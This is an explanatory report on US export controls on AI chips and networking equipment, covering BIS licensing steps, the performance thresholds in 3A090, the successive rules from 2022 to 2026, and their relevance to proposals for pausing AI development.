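# US export controls on AI chips and network equipment, and their use for a pause in AI development

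## AI chips, the networks that join them, and how export controls work

The United States restricts exports of the chips used to train and run advanced artificial intelligence. A firm that wants to send these chips, or computers containing them, to China or any of several dozen other countries must first get a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports of civilian goods with military uses. BIS introduced these controls in October 2022 and revised them a year later. Since November 2026 it has also required licences for chips bound for foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

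The official purpose of the controls is military. When BIS (2023) revised them, it argued that China wants advanced chips to train AI models that improve weapons of mass destruction, conventional weapons and surveillance systems. Others want the rules to serve different aims, and three views now compete. One is that the United States should deny advanced chips to China to keep its lead in AI and military power. Another is that it should sell American chips widely, so that the rest of the world builds its AI on American technology. The third is that governments should use their control over chips to pause dangerous AI development wherever it takes place. A pause here means a binding stop or limit on training more capable AI systems, in one country or by agreement among several.

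### Why training takes thousands of chips

An AI chip (also called an accelerator or data-centre GPU) is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, which consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, performs roughly 10^15 arithmetic operations a second at 16-bit precision. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on the makers of general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 operations (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). One H100 at full speed would need 10^10 seconds, or about 317 years, to perform that many. Ten thousand of them would need twelve days at full speed, or about a month at the 40 per cent or so of full speed that large training runs tend to sustain. According to Ansari, the amount of computing that goes into frontier models doubles about every six months.

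High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked memory placed beside the processor to supply data fast enough to keep it working. The common version of the H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM and reads about 3.35 trillion bytes a second. A model with 400 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, takes up 800 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. That fills the memory of ten H100s, and the working data of the training run is usually several times larger. To avoid sitting idle, the processor has to perform about 300 operations on each byte it fetches. Training mostly reaches that ratio because it uses each number repeatedly. A finished model writing an answer word by word often does not, so a chip with fast memory and modest arithmetic speed can be more useful for that work than its arithmetic speed suggests.

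Chips that share the work of training a model have to exchange results. Developers commonly give each group of chips a full copy of the model and its own share of the training data. Each group calculates how the parameters should change, and then all the groups average their results before any can take the next step. A training run repeats this many thousands of times. Within a group, developers often split single layers of the model across chips, which must then exchange partial results several times per layer. Slow links between chips leave expensive processors idle while they wait for data.

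These links are called interconnect, and they use two kinds of equipment. Inside a server or rack, Nvidia's chips use NVLink, a proprietary connection, with switch chips that let every processor reach every other at full speed. In the H100 generation, NVLink usually joined eight chips in one server; later systems join 72 in one rack. Between racks, data travels over a network of cables and switches that uses either InfiniBand, a supercomputing standard for which Nvidia is the main supplier, or Ethernet, the ordinary data-centre standard, which many firms sell. An H100 can send about 450 gigabytes a second over NVLink, while the network port that typically serves it carries about 50. Developers therefore keep the constant exchanges between chips that share a layer inside the rack, and use the outside network for the less frequent averaging.

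### How an export control works

The chip controls are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS administers and which cover many kinds of goods. BIS determines what an exporter must do by starting from five facts about a transaction: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does. BIS's *Export Control Decision Tree* (2026) turns these into a sequence, which for a chip runs roughly as follows.

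1. The exporter asks whether the item is subject to the EAR at all. Everything inside the United States is, and so is everything of US origin wherever it now sits. Some foreign-made goods are too, including those with enough controlled American content by value (for most destinations, more than 25 per cent).
2. The exporter classifies the item by finding its entry, or Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), on the Commerce Control List. Advanced AI chips fall under ECCN 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090, with numerical thresholds deciding which chips count as advanced. BIS labels goods that are subject to the EAR but absent from the list EAR99, and most of those ship freely.
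3. The exporter checks the destination. Each ECCN carries one or more reasons for control, such as national security, and BIS publishes a chart of countries against reasons, in which an X means that a licence is required. For AI chips the reason that matters most is "regional stability", and BIS sets the destinations by groups of countries.
4. The exporter checks the user and the use, because some buyers and some purposes require a licence whatever the chart shows.
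5. If a licence is required, the exporter looks for a licence exception, which is a standing permission with conditions attached. If none fits, the exporter applies to BIS.

According to BIS, only a relatively small percentage of exports subject to the EAR require a license application.

BIS publishes a review policy for each type of licence application. Under a presumption of approval, officials grant the licence unless they find a reason to refuse, while under a presumption of denial they refuse it unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. Case-by-case review starts with no presumption. In its 2023 rule, BIS adopted a presumption of denial for AI chips going to Macau and to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It adopted a presumption of approval for the other countries the rule covered, unless the buyer or its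 ultimate parent company was headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country.

The review policy can matter more than the licence requirement. In January 2026, BIS (2026) moved chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China and Macau, if the applicant meets certain conditions. The chips stayed on the control list and sellers still needed a licence, but they had a better chance of getting one.

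BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines three kinds of movement that can require a licence. An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. A reexport is a shipment of an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within a single foreign country. A shipment that passes through Singapore on its way to Shenzhen counts as a shipment to China. The definitions don't cover sales between American companies inside the United States, which is an important limit on using the EAR for a pause at home. They also don't cover customers abroad who rent time on a chip over a network.

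### One chip from a Taiwanese factory to a foreign buyer

Suppose Nvidia designs an H100-class chip in California, and TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, produces it in Taiwan. A server builder in Mexico fits eight of these chips into a server, and a cloud company in a fourth country buys it, so the finished chips may never enter the United States.

BIS controls chips made abroad through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to foreign-made goods produced with US technology or equipment. The version for advanced computing applies if the chip is the direct product of listed American technology or software, such as the programs engineers use to lay out its circuits. It also applies if the chip comes from a plant in which a major component, such as an etching or inspection machine, is itself the direct product of such technology. In both cases, the chip or computer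 must also fall under 3A090, 4A090 or a handful of related entries. Because every leading chip factory uses American machines, the rule in practice covers every chip TSMC makes that exceeds the thresholds.

A chip manufacturer does not always know what a customer's design is for, and the customer might understate the chip's performance. When a manufacturer or packaging company ships a logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometre or finer process, BIS therefore presumes that it is a 3A090 chip meant for data centres. TSMC's shipment to Mexico is a reexport even though the chip has never been in the United States, and so is the onward shipment of the finished server.

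Whether the builder needs a licence for that journey depends on the buyer. The outcomes below are based on the 2023 and January 2026 rules and exclude the separate requirement for data centres that rent to Chinese companies.

| Buyer of the server | Licence needed? | Review policy |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese company with a Japanese parent | No | None |
| Saudi company with a Saudi parent | Yes | Presumption of approval |
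| Japanese subsidiary of a Chinese company | Yes | No presumption of approval |
| Company in Shanghai | Yes | Presumption of denial, or case by case if the applicant meets the 2026 conditions |
| Company on the Entity List | Yes | The policy stated in the company's entry |

It was unclear for a time whether buyers like the Japanese subsidiary still needed a licence. BIS first applied the requirement to them in November 2023. For the most powerful chips, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 then folded it into a new worldwide licence requirement, but in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce that rule's new requirements. BIS guidance issued in June 2026 confirmed that the older requirement still applied, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026). It covers companies headquartered in D:5 countries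 or Macau, wherever they operate. It also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there, even if there are other owners in between, according to another firm's note, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*.

The Entity List is a published list of foreign companies, institutes and people to whom nobody may send specified items without a licence. By July 2024 it had about 715 Chinese entries, including Huawei. Some entries carry a footnote that applies a wider foreign direct product rule. Under footnote 4, for instance, a foreign-made product well below the AI chip thresholds can be subject to the EAR if it comes from listed American technology and the seller knows that the named company is the purchaser, a consignee or the end user. A listed company can avoid the restrictions by buying through a subsidiary with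 a different name. In September 2025 BIS extended the list to subsidiaries that listed companies own by half or more, but it suspended that change two months later, after talks with China. The suspension now runs to 10 January 2027. For advanced chips, the headquarters test closes part of this gap, but only for buyers whose parent is in Macau or a D:5 country.

All this assumes that the seller knows who the buyer is. BIS's *Definitions of Terms* defines "knowledge" broadly, to include both certainty and an awareness of a high probability that something is so. That awareness is inferred from a person's conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of the facts. If a newly founded Japanese company orders a thousand servers, has no building to put them in, and asks for delivery to a freight forwarder, a server builder who decides not to ask questions may well "know", in the legal sense, that the servers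 are going somewhere else. The standard has been in the EAR since 1996. It matches the one in the US law on foreign bribery, where, as NYU Compliance & Enforcement explains, it is used against companies that pay bribes through agents and choose not to find out. It is much less effective against a good forgery, because a builder who makes proper checks and is still deceived lacks knowledge, even though the servers have been diverted.

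### Physical control, and why advocates of a pause look to chips

An export licence binds the parties to a sale and gives the government grounds to punish them, but it does not change the chip itself. BIS may check a buyer before granting a licence and may inspect the goods after delivery, but between visits it depends on what people report. Diversion is the movement of a controlled chip to a place or user that its licence, or the rules, do not allow. According to Ansari, export controls depend on somebody being able to verify the end use after the sale, detect diversion through third countries and stop the buyer from obtaining equivalent computing elsewhere, but the controls provide none of these abilities.

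A physical control, by contrast, acts on the hardware or the site that houses it. A government might keep a register of chips and inspect data centres against it. It might also require proof of each chip's location, limit the bandwidth between chips, gather them into a few monitored sites, or shut them down. Some of these measures need only inspectors and paperwork, but others need circuits that nobody has yet built to the necessary standard. Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would rely on most are also the least mature.

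People who want a pause in AI development focus on chips because they are much easier to control than algorithms and trained models, which anyone can copy. Inspectors can count chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each and use a lot of electricity when thousands of them run together. Few firms can make them. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC manufactures nearly all of the leading American designs, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce almost all of the high-bandwidth memory. A handful of governments could in principle supervise all of these companies. This may not last, since Chinese firms are working on substitutes for each of these suppliers. Ansari estimates that this concentration will keep hardware controls workable for about as long as engineers would need to develop and deploy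 the most demanding ones.

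## Which chips need a licence, and how the thresholds were drawn

An exporter can tell from a chip's data sheet whether it falls under ECCN 3A090, because the limits are numerical. BIS based them on particular products. In October 2022 it set them just below the specifications of Nvidia's A100. Nvidia slowed one part of its chips to get under the limits, and a year later BIS set new ones that covered the slowed chips. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fall just below the new limits. Since 2025 the US government has kept those limits and has mostly decided which chips to license for China one model at a time.

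### Total processing performance and the 2022 limit

The rules measure a chip's speed as total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps the chip can perform each second, in trillions. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Chip makers count that as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. In practice, an exporter takes the operations per second from the data sheet and multiplies by the bit length. In the worked example in the text of 3A090 in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, a February 2025 correction notice, 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 600 trillion at 8 bits both come to 4,800.

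Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8 bits, and either figure gives a TPP of about 15,800. If the results for different bit lengths differ, the highest one counts. The calculation uses the "dense" rate, which assumes the chip processes every number. Nvidia often lists the "sparse" rate in its data sheets, which assumes the chip skips some of the zeros. The sparse rate is twice as high, so anyone using it to calculate the H100's TPP has to halve it first.

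Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China if its TPP was 4,800 or more and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The A100, which Nvidia had sold since 2020, had a TPP of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia could sell the A800 and H800 to China without a licence because their links were slower. The H800 had the same TPP as the H100, more than three times the limit. In the same rule, BIS introduced a separate control on certain items intended for a supercomputer in China, and this control came up again in the dispute over the H20.

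### October 2023: performance density

According to *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures* (2025), the January rule that the February notice corrected, BIS had learned by 2023 that some chips not covered by the 2022 limits could train AI models nearly as well as the covered chips. In October 2023 BIS therefore dropped the condition on link speed and controlled any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, including the A800, the H800 and the RTX 4090, a graphics card for computer games with a TPP of about 5,300.

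By then, Chinese companies had been able to buy the A800 and H800 for about a year. Some firms had asked for longer notice before such rules took effect. BIS replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire chipmaking machines and stockpile parts for future supercomputers.

A TPP limit alone still leaves an obvious way round. A designer could divide the H100's circuits among four smaller chips with a TPP of about 4,000 each, and a customer could buy four times as many. When BIS announced the 2023 rule, it described its second measure as a way to pre-empt such workarounds:

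performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

The die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. The applicable area is the total area of all logic dies that use non-planar transistors, the raised kind that manufacturers adopted at around 16 nanometres. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 19.4. Cutting the design into quarters divides both TPP and area by four, so the density stays the same. A designer can lower the density only by doing less computing on the same amount of silicon, which makes each unit of computing more expensive.

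These are the limits in 3A090, including the paragraph on memory that BIS added in 2024:

| Paragraph | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 3A090.a | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a performance density of 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | TPP from 2,400 to just under 4,800 with a density from 1.6 to just under 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.c | High-bandwidth memory that delivers more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre |

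Paragraphs .a and .b exempt chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres, unless their TPP reaches 4,800. The distinction between the paragraphs matters mainly for licence exceptions. Sellers of data-centre chips in .b can use the Notified Advanced Computing exception, which lets them go ahead with a planned sale to China if they notify BIS and it does not object. Gaming chips above 4,800 can also qualify for this exception, but data-centre chips in .a cannot.

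A chip with a TPP just under the 4,800 threshold needs about 811 square millimetres of silicon to stay below the density threshold of 5.92, and that is roughly the largest die that chipmaking machines can print in one piece. Such a chip would still fall under .b. A chip with a die the size of the H100's falls outside both paragraphs only if its TPP is below 2,400.

Nvidia's H20 uses that die with much of its arithmetic capacity disabled. It performs about 296 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, 1.3 per cent below the 2,400 limit, and a density of 2.9. Nvidia planned two smaller chips for China at the same time, and specifications circulating then also put them just under the limits. The L20 had a density of about 3.14 against a limit of 3.2, and the L2 had a TPP of about 1,540 against a limit of 1,600.

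The 2023 limits worked for arithmetic speed, since a buyer needs between six and seven H20s to match one H100. But neither formula includes memory, and the H20 reads its memory at 4,000 gigabytes a second, compared with 3,350 for the H100. An H20 could therefore be up to about 20 per cent faster than an H100 at running trained models, where memory speed often matters most.

### December 2024: high-bandwidth memory

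BIS's next rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), did control high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but only when it is sold on its own. The rule added paragraph .c, with compliance required from 31 December 2024. BIS's reason was that advanced AI models need the capacity and bandwidth that HBM supplies. Exporters now need a licence to export this memory to Macau or any D:5 country, including China. The threshold is based on memory bandwidth density, which is the memory's bandwidth divided by the area of its package or stack.

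BIS's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* allows some sales of memory above the limit of 2. The memory must be below 3.3 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, and the seller must be based in the United States or one of a group of close partner countries and meet further conditions. The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* estimated which generations of memory this allows, using a guessed area of 100 to 125 square millimetres per stack. It put HBM2, then eight years old, at 3.1, which is below the 3.3 limit, and its successor, HBM2E, at 3.7 to 4.6, which is too high. On the same areas, an HBM3 stack running at 819 gigabytes a second would be at 6.6 to 8.2.

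Paragraph .c therefore hurts Chinese companies that design their own AI processors and need to buy memory for them. It does not apply to memory packaged with a chip whose main function is processing. In the first few months of 2025, for example, a Chinese company could buy an H20 with 96 gigabytes of HBM3 attached, but could not buy a separate stack of HBM3 from a supplier subject to the rule.

### January 2025: the foundry due-diligence rule

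The January 2025 rule addressed the risk that customers of contract manufacturers, or foundries, might understate a chip's performance. BIS explained that a foundry could not simply check for itself, because the design file does not easily reveal how fast a chip is and the contract may forbid the foundry from examining the file closely. Even an accurate figure for one die can mislead, because a packaging company may later combine that die with others into a product above the limits.

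BIS wrote that this risk was "not hypothetical". In October 2024 the analysis firm TechInsights had found a TSMC die in one of Huawei's AI processors, although Huawei had been on the Entity List since 2019.

Earlier guidance had told foundries to be suspicious of chips with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. BIS concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the limits in 3A090, so the guidance missed them. The 2025 rule made suspicion the default by introducing the presumption about chips made with a 16/14-nanometre or finer process. A foundry or packaging company can overcome it in three ways:

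- A designer that BIS has approved, or that qualifies as authorised, attests that the chip's TPP and performance density are below the limits.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attests that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company on BIS's approved list attests to the same count.

For chips without HBM, the permitted count rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. Transistor count is a cruder measure than TPP, but a foundry can estimate it without trusting its customer, by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors its process fits into a square millimetre. At 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a die reaches 30 billion at 300 square millimetres. The H100 has 80 billion transistors.

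An authorised designer must be based in Taiwan or one of the listed partner countries, have no parent company from China or another D:5 country, and agree to give the foundry information that it then reports to BIS. This status was due to become temporary in April 2026, after which designers would have to apply for approval. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026. For chips from designers that are neither approved nor authorised, the November 2026 rule narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

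### The AI Diffusion Rule

In the same week of January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published a much broader rule. All the earlier controls had applied to particular countries, buyers or uses. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send the most advanced chips anywhere in the world. BIS argued that every export of advanced models, or of the means to make them, carries some risk of theft or diversion, even when the buyer is in an allied country. It also accepted that foreign companies need large numbers of chips if the benefits of AI are to spread, and that American developers may need to build data centres abroad. The rule was an attempt to allow the second and third while limiting the first, with three groups of countries:

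- Eighteen close partners, among them Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips with few restrictions.
- The D:5 countries and Macau remained under a presumption of denial.
- Every other country had a ceiling of about 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equivalent to roughly 50,000 H100s. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100-equivalents per buyer per year could go ahead without a licence, and approved data-centre operators could get more than the country ceiling allowed.

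The rule also controlled model weights, which are a trained model's parameters. Anyone who steals the weights gets the result of the training run without needing the chips. A new entry on the control list, 4E091, covered the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but not weights that developers publish for anyone to download.

BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule when its compliance date arrived on 15 May 2025, but the text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. During that time a large shipment to Brazil legally needed a licence, but BIS did not enforce the requirement. BIS rescinded the rule in November 2026, as The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) reported. The law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rescission ended the country tiers and the programme for approved data-centre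 operators. The November 2026 rule that made these changes also added Brazil and four other countries to those for which exporters need a licence.

The Diffusion Rule matters for a pause because it is the closest that US export controls have come to managing the world's supply of computing. It limited the total quantity of chips by country, whereas 3A090 only classifies individual chips. It also covered trained models. But the rule never operated, so nobody knows whether BIS could have run it.

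### The H20 in 2025

The Trump administration restricted the H20 without changing 3A090. On 9 April 2025 it informed Nvidia that the chip now needed a licence for China. BIS can impose a requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, without publishing a rule. Nvidia told investors that the requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use.

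In July Nvidia announced that the government had assured it that it would grant the licences after all. Neither the chip nor the published limits had changed. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a trade agreement with China over rare-earth magnets. In August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from these sales. Later that month Nvidia told investors that no regulation set out the payment. Its legal basis was doubtful, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the statute behind the EAR forbids fees for licence applications.

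On 8 December 2025 the president announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25 per cent going to the US government.

### The rule of January 2026

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the December announcement into effect on 15 January 2026. In BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, argued that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

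To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The bandwidth total includes memory outside the chip's package, so a designer can't get under the limit by moving memory elsewhere on the board. It excludes traffic to that outside memory if the exporter already counts it as interconnect. The following table applies the limits to the dense-arithmetic figures that Nvidia and AMD publish.

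| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Paragraph of 3A090 | Below both 2026 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | None | Yes |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | .a | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | .a | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 | .a | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8,000 | .a | No |

The TPP limit is less than half a per cent above the MI325X's TPP, so BIS again seems to have set a threshold to fit a particular product. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 with faster and larger memory. With a licence, a Chinese company can now buy an H200, which has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20, or an MI325X, which has nearly nine times.

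The new policy applies only to exports from the United States to end users in China and Macau. Chips shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan or a server builder in Mexico still face a presumption of denial. As the law firm Pillsbury (2026) points out, manufacturers have to bring foreign-made chips into the United States before they can export them under this policy. Sales to the foreign branches of Chinese companies also face a presumption of denial, so a Chinese cloud company might get a licence for H200s in Shanghai and be refused one for the same chips in Singapore.

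#### Supply and the 50 per cent cap

Several conditions protect American buyers. The applicant must certify that the exports won't delay any US customer's order for its advanced chips, and that they won't divert foundry capacity from similar or better chips for US users. Taken literally, the foundry condition is very demanding, because a factory running at full capacity could always use the same line for another customer. Pillsbury reports that John Molenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, wrote to the Commerce Department on 14 January that the worldwide memory shortage might also make the conditions hard to meet.

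The rule also caps exports to China and Macau at 50 per cent of what the applicant has supplied to US customers for use in the United States. The binding text sets this cap in aggregate TPP, counted from the date the chip first went to commercial customers in the United States until the date of the application. BIS's introduction to the rule instead refers to the amount of "product shipped", which sounds like a count of units.

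For a single model, capping total TPP and capping the number of chips give the same limit. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, their TPP would total 15.8 billion, and Nvidia could export half of that, 7.9 billion, or half a million chips. The two caps would differ only if BIS treated faster and slower versions as the same product, in which case the TPP cap would allow more of the slower chips. The cap is cumulative, so it rises with each additional sale to an American customer.

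It matters more whether the cap applies to each licence separately or to all of an exporter's licences combined. The law firm Covington (2026) describes the cap as applying to chips exported "under the license". On that reading, an exporter with three licences might send China more than half of the American total. But the binding text refers to the TPP exported to China or Macau without limiting it to one licence, and BIS's introduction refers to aggregate shipments. A single cap across all of an exporter's licences therefore seems the better reading.

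#### Laboratory tests

Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must confirm the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and in-package memory capacity. The laboratory can test a sample it selects from the batch. It must be based in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. BIS can withdraw a laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason, and the exporter then loses case-by-case review until it finds another qualified laboratory.

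The rule requires the tests to check only performance, although BIS's press release says they verify the product's "performance and security". The laboratory does not have to look for tampering or confirm that a chip could report its location later.

#### Customers and physical security

The applicant must confirm that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, or chemical or biological weapons use, and that companies on the Entity List will not receive remote access to them. It must also describe to BIS how the Chinese recipient checks its customers. If the recipient rents out computing power, the applicant must list the intended remote users that are located in, or have a parent company in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela.

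Another condition on rented computing bars the cloud company and its customers from transferring model weights trained on the chips to any end user that the application did not disclose, unless BIS authorises it. Several of China's leading developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Read literally, the condition would stop them from publishing the weights of a model they had trained on rented H200s, although BIS does not discuss that case.

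The applicant must describe the physical security at the recipient's site, but the rule sets no standard for it and includes no schedule of inspections. BIS may check certifications by any method it considers appropriate, but it will mostly rely on what an American seller has learned from a Chinese buyer.

BIS expected about 100 more applications a year. Officials can still refuse an application that meets every condition, and China can also block a sale. Covington noted in January 2026 that the Chinese government had reportedly told several companies it would not approve H200 imports, except for users such as research institutions.

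#### The 25 per cent payment

The government collects the 25 per cent as an import tariff, under a proclamation that the president issued on 14 January 2026. The export rule does not mention it. Chips bound for China have to be tested in the United States first, so when an H200 from Taiwan enters the country for its test, the importer pays 25 per cent of its value. The proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups and most other domestic uses, so in practice the tariff applies to chips on their way abroad. A tariff on imports also avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports, at least in form.

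Pillsbury says the tariff covers two bands of chips. The first, which fits the H200, has a TPP of 14,000 to 17,500 and memory bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes a second. The second, which fits the MI325X, has a TPP of 20,800 to 21,100 and bandwidth of 5,800 to 6,200. These bands are much narrower than the limits in the export rule. The H100 qualifies for case-by-case review, but its memory bandwidth is below both bands, so on these figures a seller could export it to China without paying the 25 per cent tariff. Pillsbury also identifies a possible way to avoid the tariff on the H200. The proclamation forbids refunds when chips leave the country again, but an existing customs procedure lets importers bring goods in temporarily for testing without paying duty.

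### Would a cut-down newer chip pass?

Nvidia's B200 is made of two dies that work as one chip. A single-die version would have a TPP of about 18,000 and a memory bandwidth of about 4,000 gigabytes a second, both below the limits. The press reported in 2025 that Nvidia was preparing a single-die Blackwell chip for China, called the B30A.

A chip with half the computing power of the later B300 would still exceed 21,000, because the B300 is particularly fast at 4-bit arithmetic. The full B300 performs about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second. Half of that, multiplied by four bits, gives a TPP of 30,000, and a chip's TPP is the highest result at any bit length. Nvidia would have to slow the 4-bit circuits to bring the halved chip under 21,000.

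TPP would understate the half-B200's advantage over the H200 for a developer whose model runs well enough at 4 bits. The half-B200's TPP is only 14 per cent higher, but it could perform about 4,500 trillion 4-bit operations a second. That is more than twice the H200's 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations, and the H200 has no 4-bit mode. The difference in TPP is smaller because TPP gives a 4-bit operation half the weight of an 8-bit one.

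The volume cap is half of a chip's American sales, so it would be zero for a chip made only for China. Exporters who want case-by-case review therefore can't design a chip solely for that market, as Nvidia did with the H20. According to the summary at the head of the rule, a chip must also have been commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule, which would exclude every later model. The binding text does not repeat that date. It requires the number of units shipped to American customers and an explanation of any change to the chip's specifications since its launch.

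If BIS holds to the binding text, a manufacturer could sell a new chip in the United States first and then apply to export half as many to China. American companies that can buy a B200 have little reason to want a chip with half its performance for training. However, a cheaper chip designed for running finished models might sell well in both countries, and the rule puts few limits on its design. Exporters have to report a chip's interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity and power consumption, but the rule sets no maximum for any of these or for performance density. BIS would still review a future chip case by case if it had a TPP of 20,900, used half the electricity of an H200 and had links several times as fast.

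## Network equipment and the bandwidth between chips

A Chinese company that cannot get a licence for advanced AI chips can still buy most of the equipment used to connect them. Sellers can ship Ethernet and InfiniBand switches, many network cards and ordinary cables to commercial buyers in China without a licence if they ship them separately. If these parts are inside a server that contains AI chips, the whole server needs a licence.

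The difference comes from the wording of ECCN 4A090. The entry covers computers, assemblies and components only if they contain a chip above the limits in 3A090, according to *The Commerce Control List* in the eCFR, the online edition of the regulations.

### Switches, cards and cables sold alone

Paragraph 4A003.g of the control list covers equipment "specially designed" to combine the performance of digital computers through external connections that carry more than 2.0 gigabytes a second per link in one direction. National security controls require exporters to get a licence to send this equipment to China, although a licence exception lets them ship it to many other countries. The threshold is very low by current standards. A 200-gigabit-per-second InfiniBand port carries 25 gigabytes a second (eight gigabits make one gigabyte), more than twelve times the threshold.

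Most data-centre networking seems to fall outside the entry for other reasons. A note to 4A003.g excludes internal connections such as backplanes, passive equipment such as plain cables, and the interfaces that connect a computer to a network, which the regulations call "network access controllers" and "communication channel controllers". The note does not exclude switches, but a manufacturer can argue that an Ethernet or InfiniBand switch is not specially designed to combine computers, because it also connects storage and ordinary servers.

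PNY's *NVIDIA Networking Linecard* (2023), a distributor's catalogue, lists Nvidia's 400-gigabit Ethernet switches and 200-gigabit InfiniBand switches under 5A991, an export-control entry for telecommunications equipment not covered by other entries. That entry carries only anti-terrorism controls, which do not apply to China. The catalogue covers products a generation or more old. For current products, NVIDIA's *Export Regulations* page offers a search by part number, but the company does not guarantee the results.

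A network card's export classification depends more on encryption than on speed. PNY lists the 200-gigabit ConnectX-6 Dx in versions with nearly identical part numbers. The version with encryption falls under 5A002, the main entry for encryption products, and the version without it falls under 5A991. The newer ConnectX-7 carries 400 gigabits a second and can encrypt traffic in hardware, according to NVIDIA's *ConnectX-7 Adapter Cards Firmware Release Notes* (2025), so versions with that function switched on probably fall under 5A002 too. Sellers can often ship 5A002 products to private companies in China under License Exception ENC, which covers commercial encryption. Encryption doesn't exempt an AI server from the chip controls, because the encryption entries have their own paragraphs (5A002.z and 5A992.z) for products that also meet the limits in 4A090.

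Optical modules, which turn electrical signals into light, contain powered lasers, so the exclusion for passive equipment does not obviously cover them. The seller therefore has to show that the module serves data networks in general.

NVLink switches are the hardest to class as general networking equipment, since their only purpose is to make many AI chips work as one. A separately sold unit that connects the servers in a rack could well fall under 4A003.g, unless BIS accepts that connections within one rack are internal. The bare switch chip does almost no arithmetic, so it is far below the limits in 3A090. It appears to fall under 3A991.p.2, which covers chips that exchange 150 gigabytes a second or more with other chips and again carries only anti-terrorism controls.

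| Item | Likely entry | Licence for an ordinary commercial buyer in China? |
|---|---|---|
| Ethernet or InfiniBand switch | 5A991 | No |
| Network card without encryption | 5A991 | No |
| Network card with encryption | 5A002 | Yes, unless License Exception ENC applies |
| Plain copper cable or optical fibre | Outside 4A003.g | No |
| Bare NVLink switch chip | 3A991.p.2 | No |
| NVLink switch unit for a rack | Possibly 4A003.g | Yes, if 4A003.g applies |
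| Any of these inside an H100 server | 4A090 | Yes |

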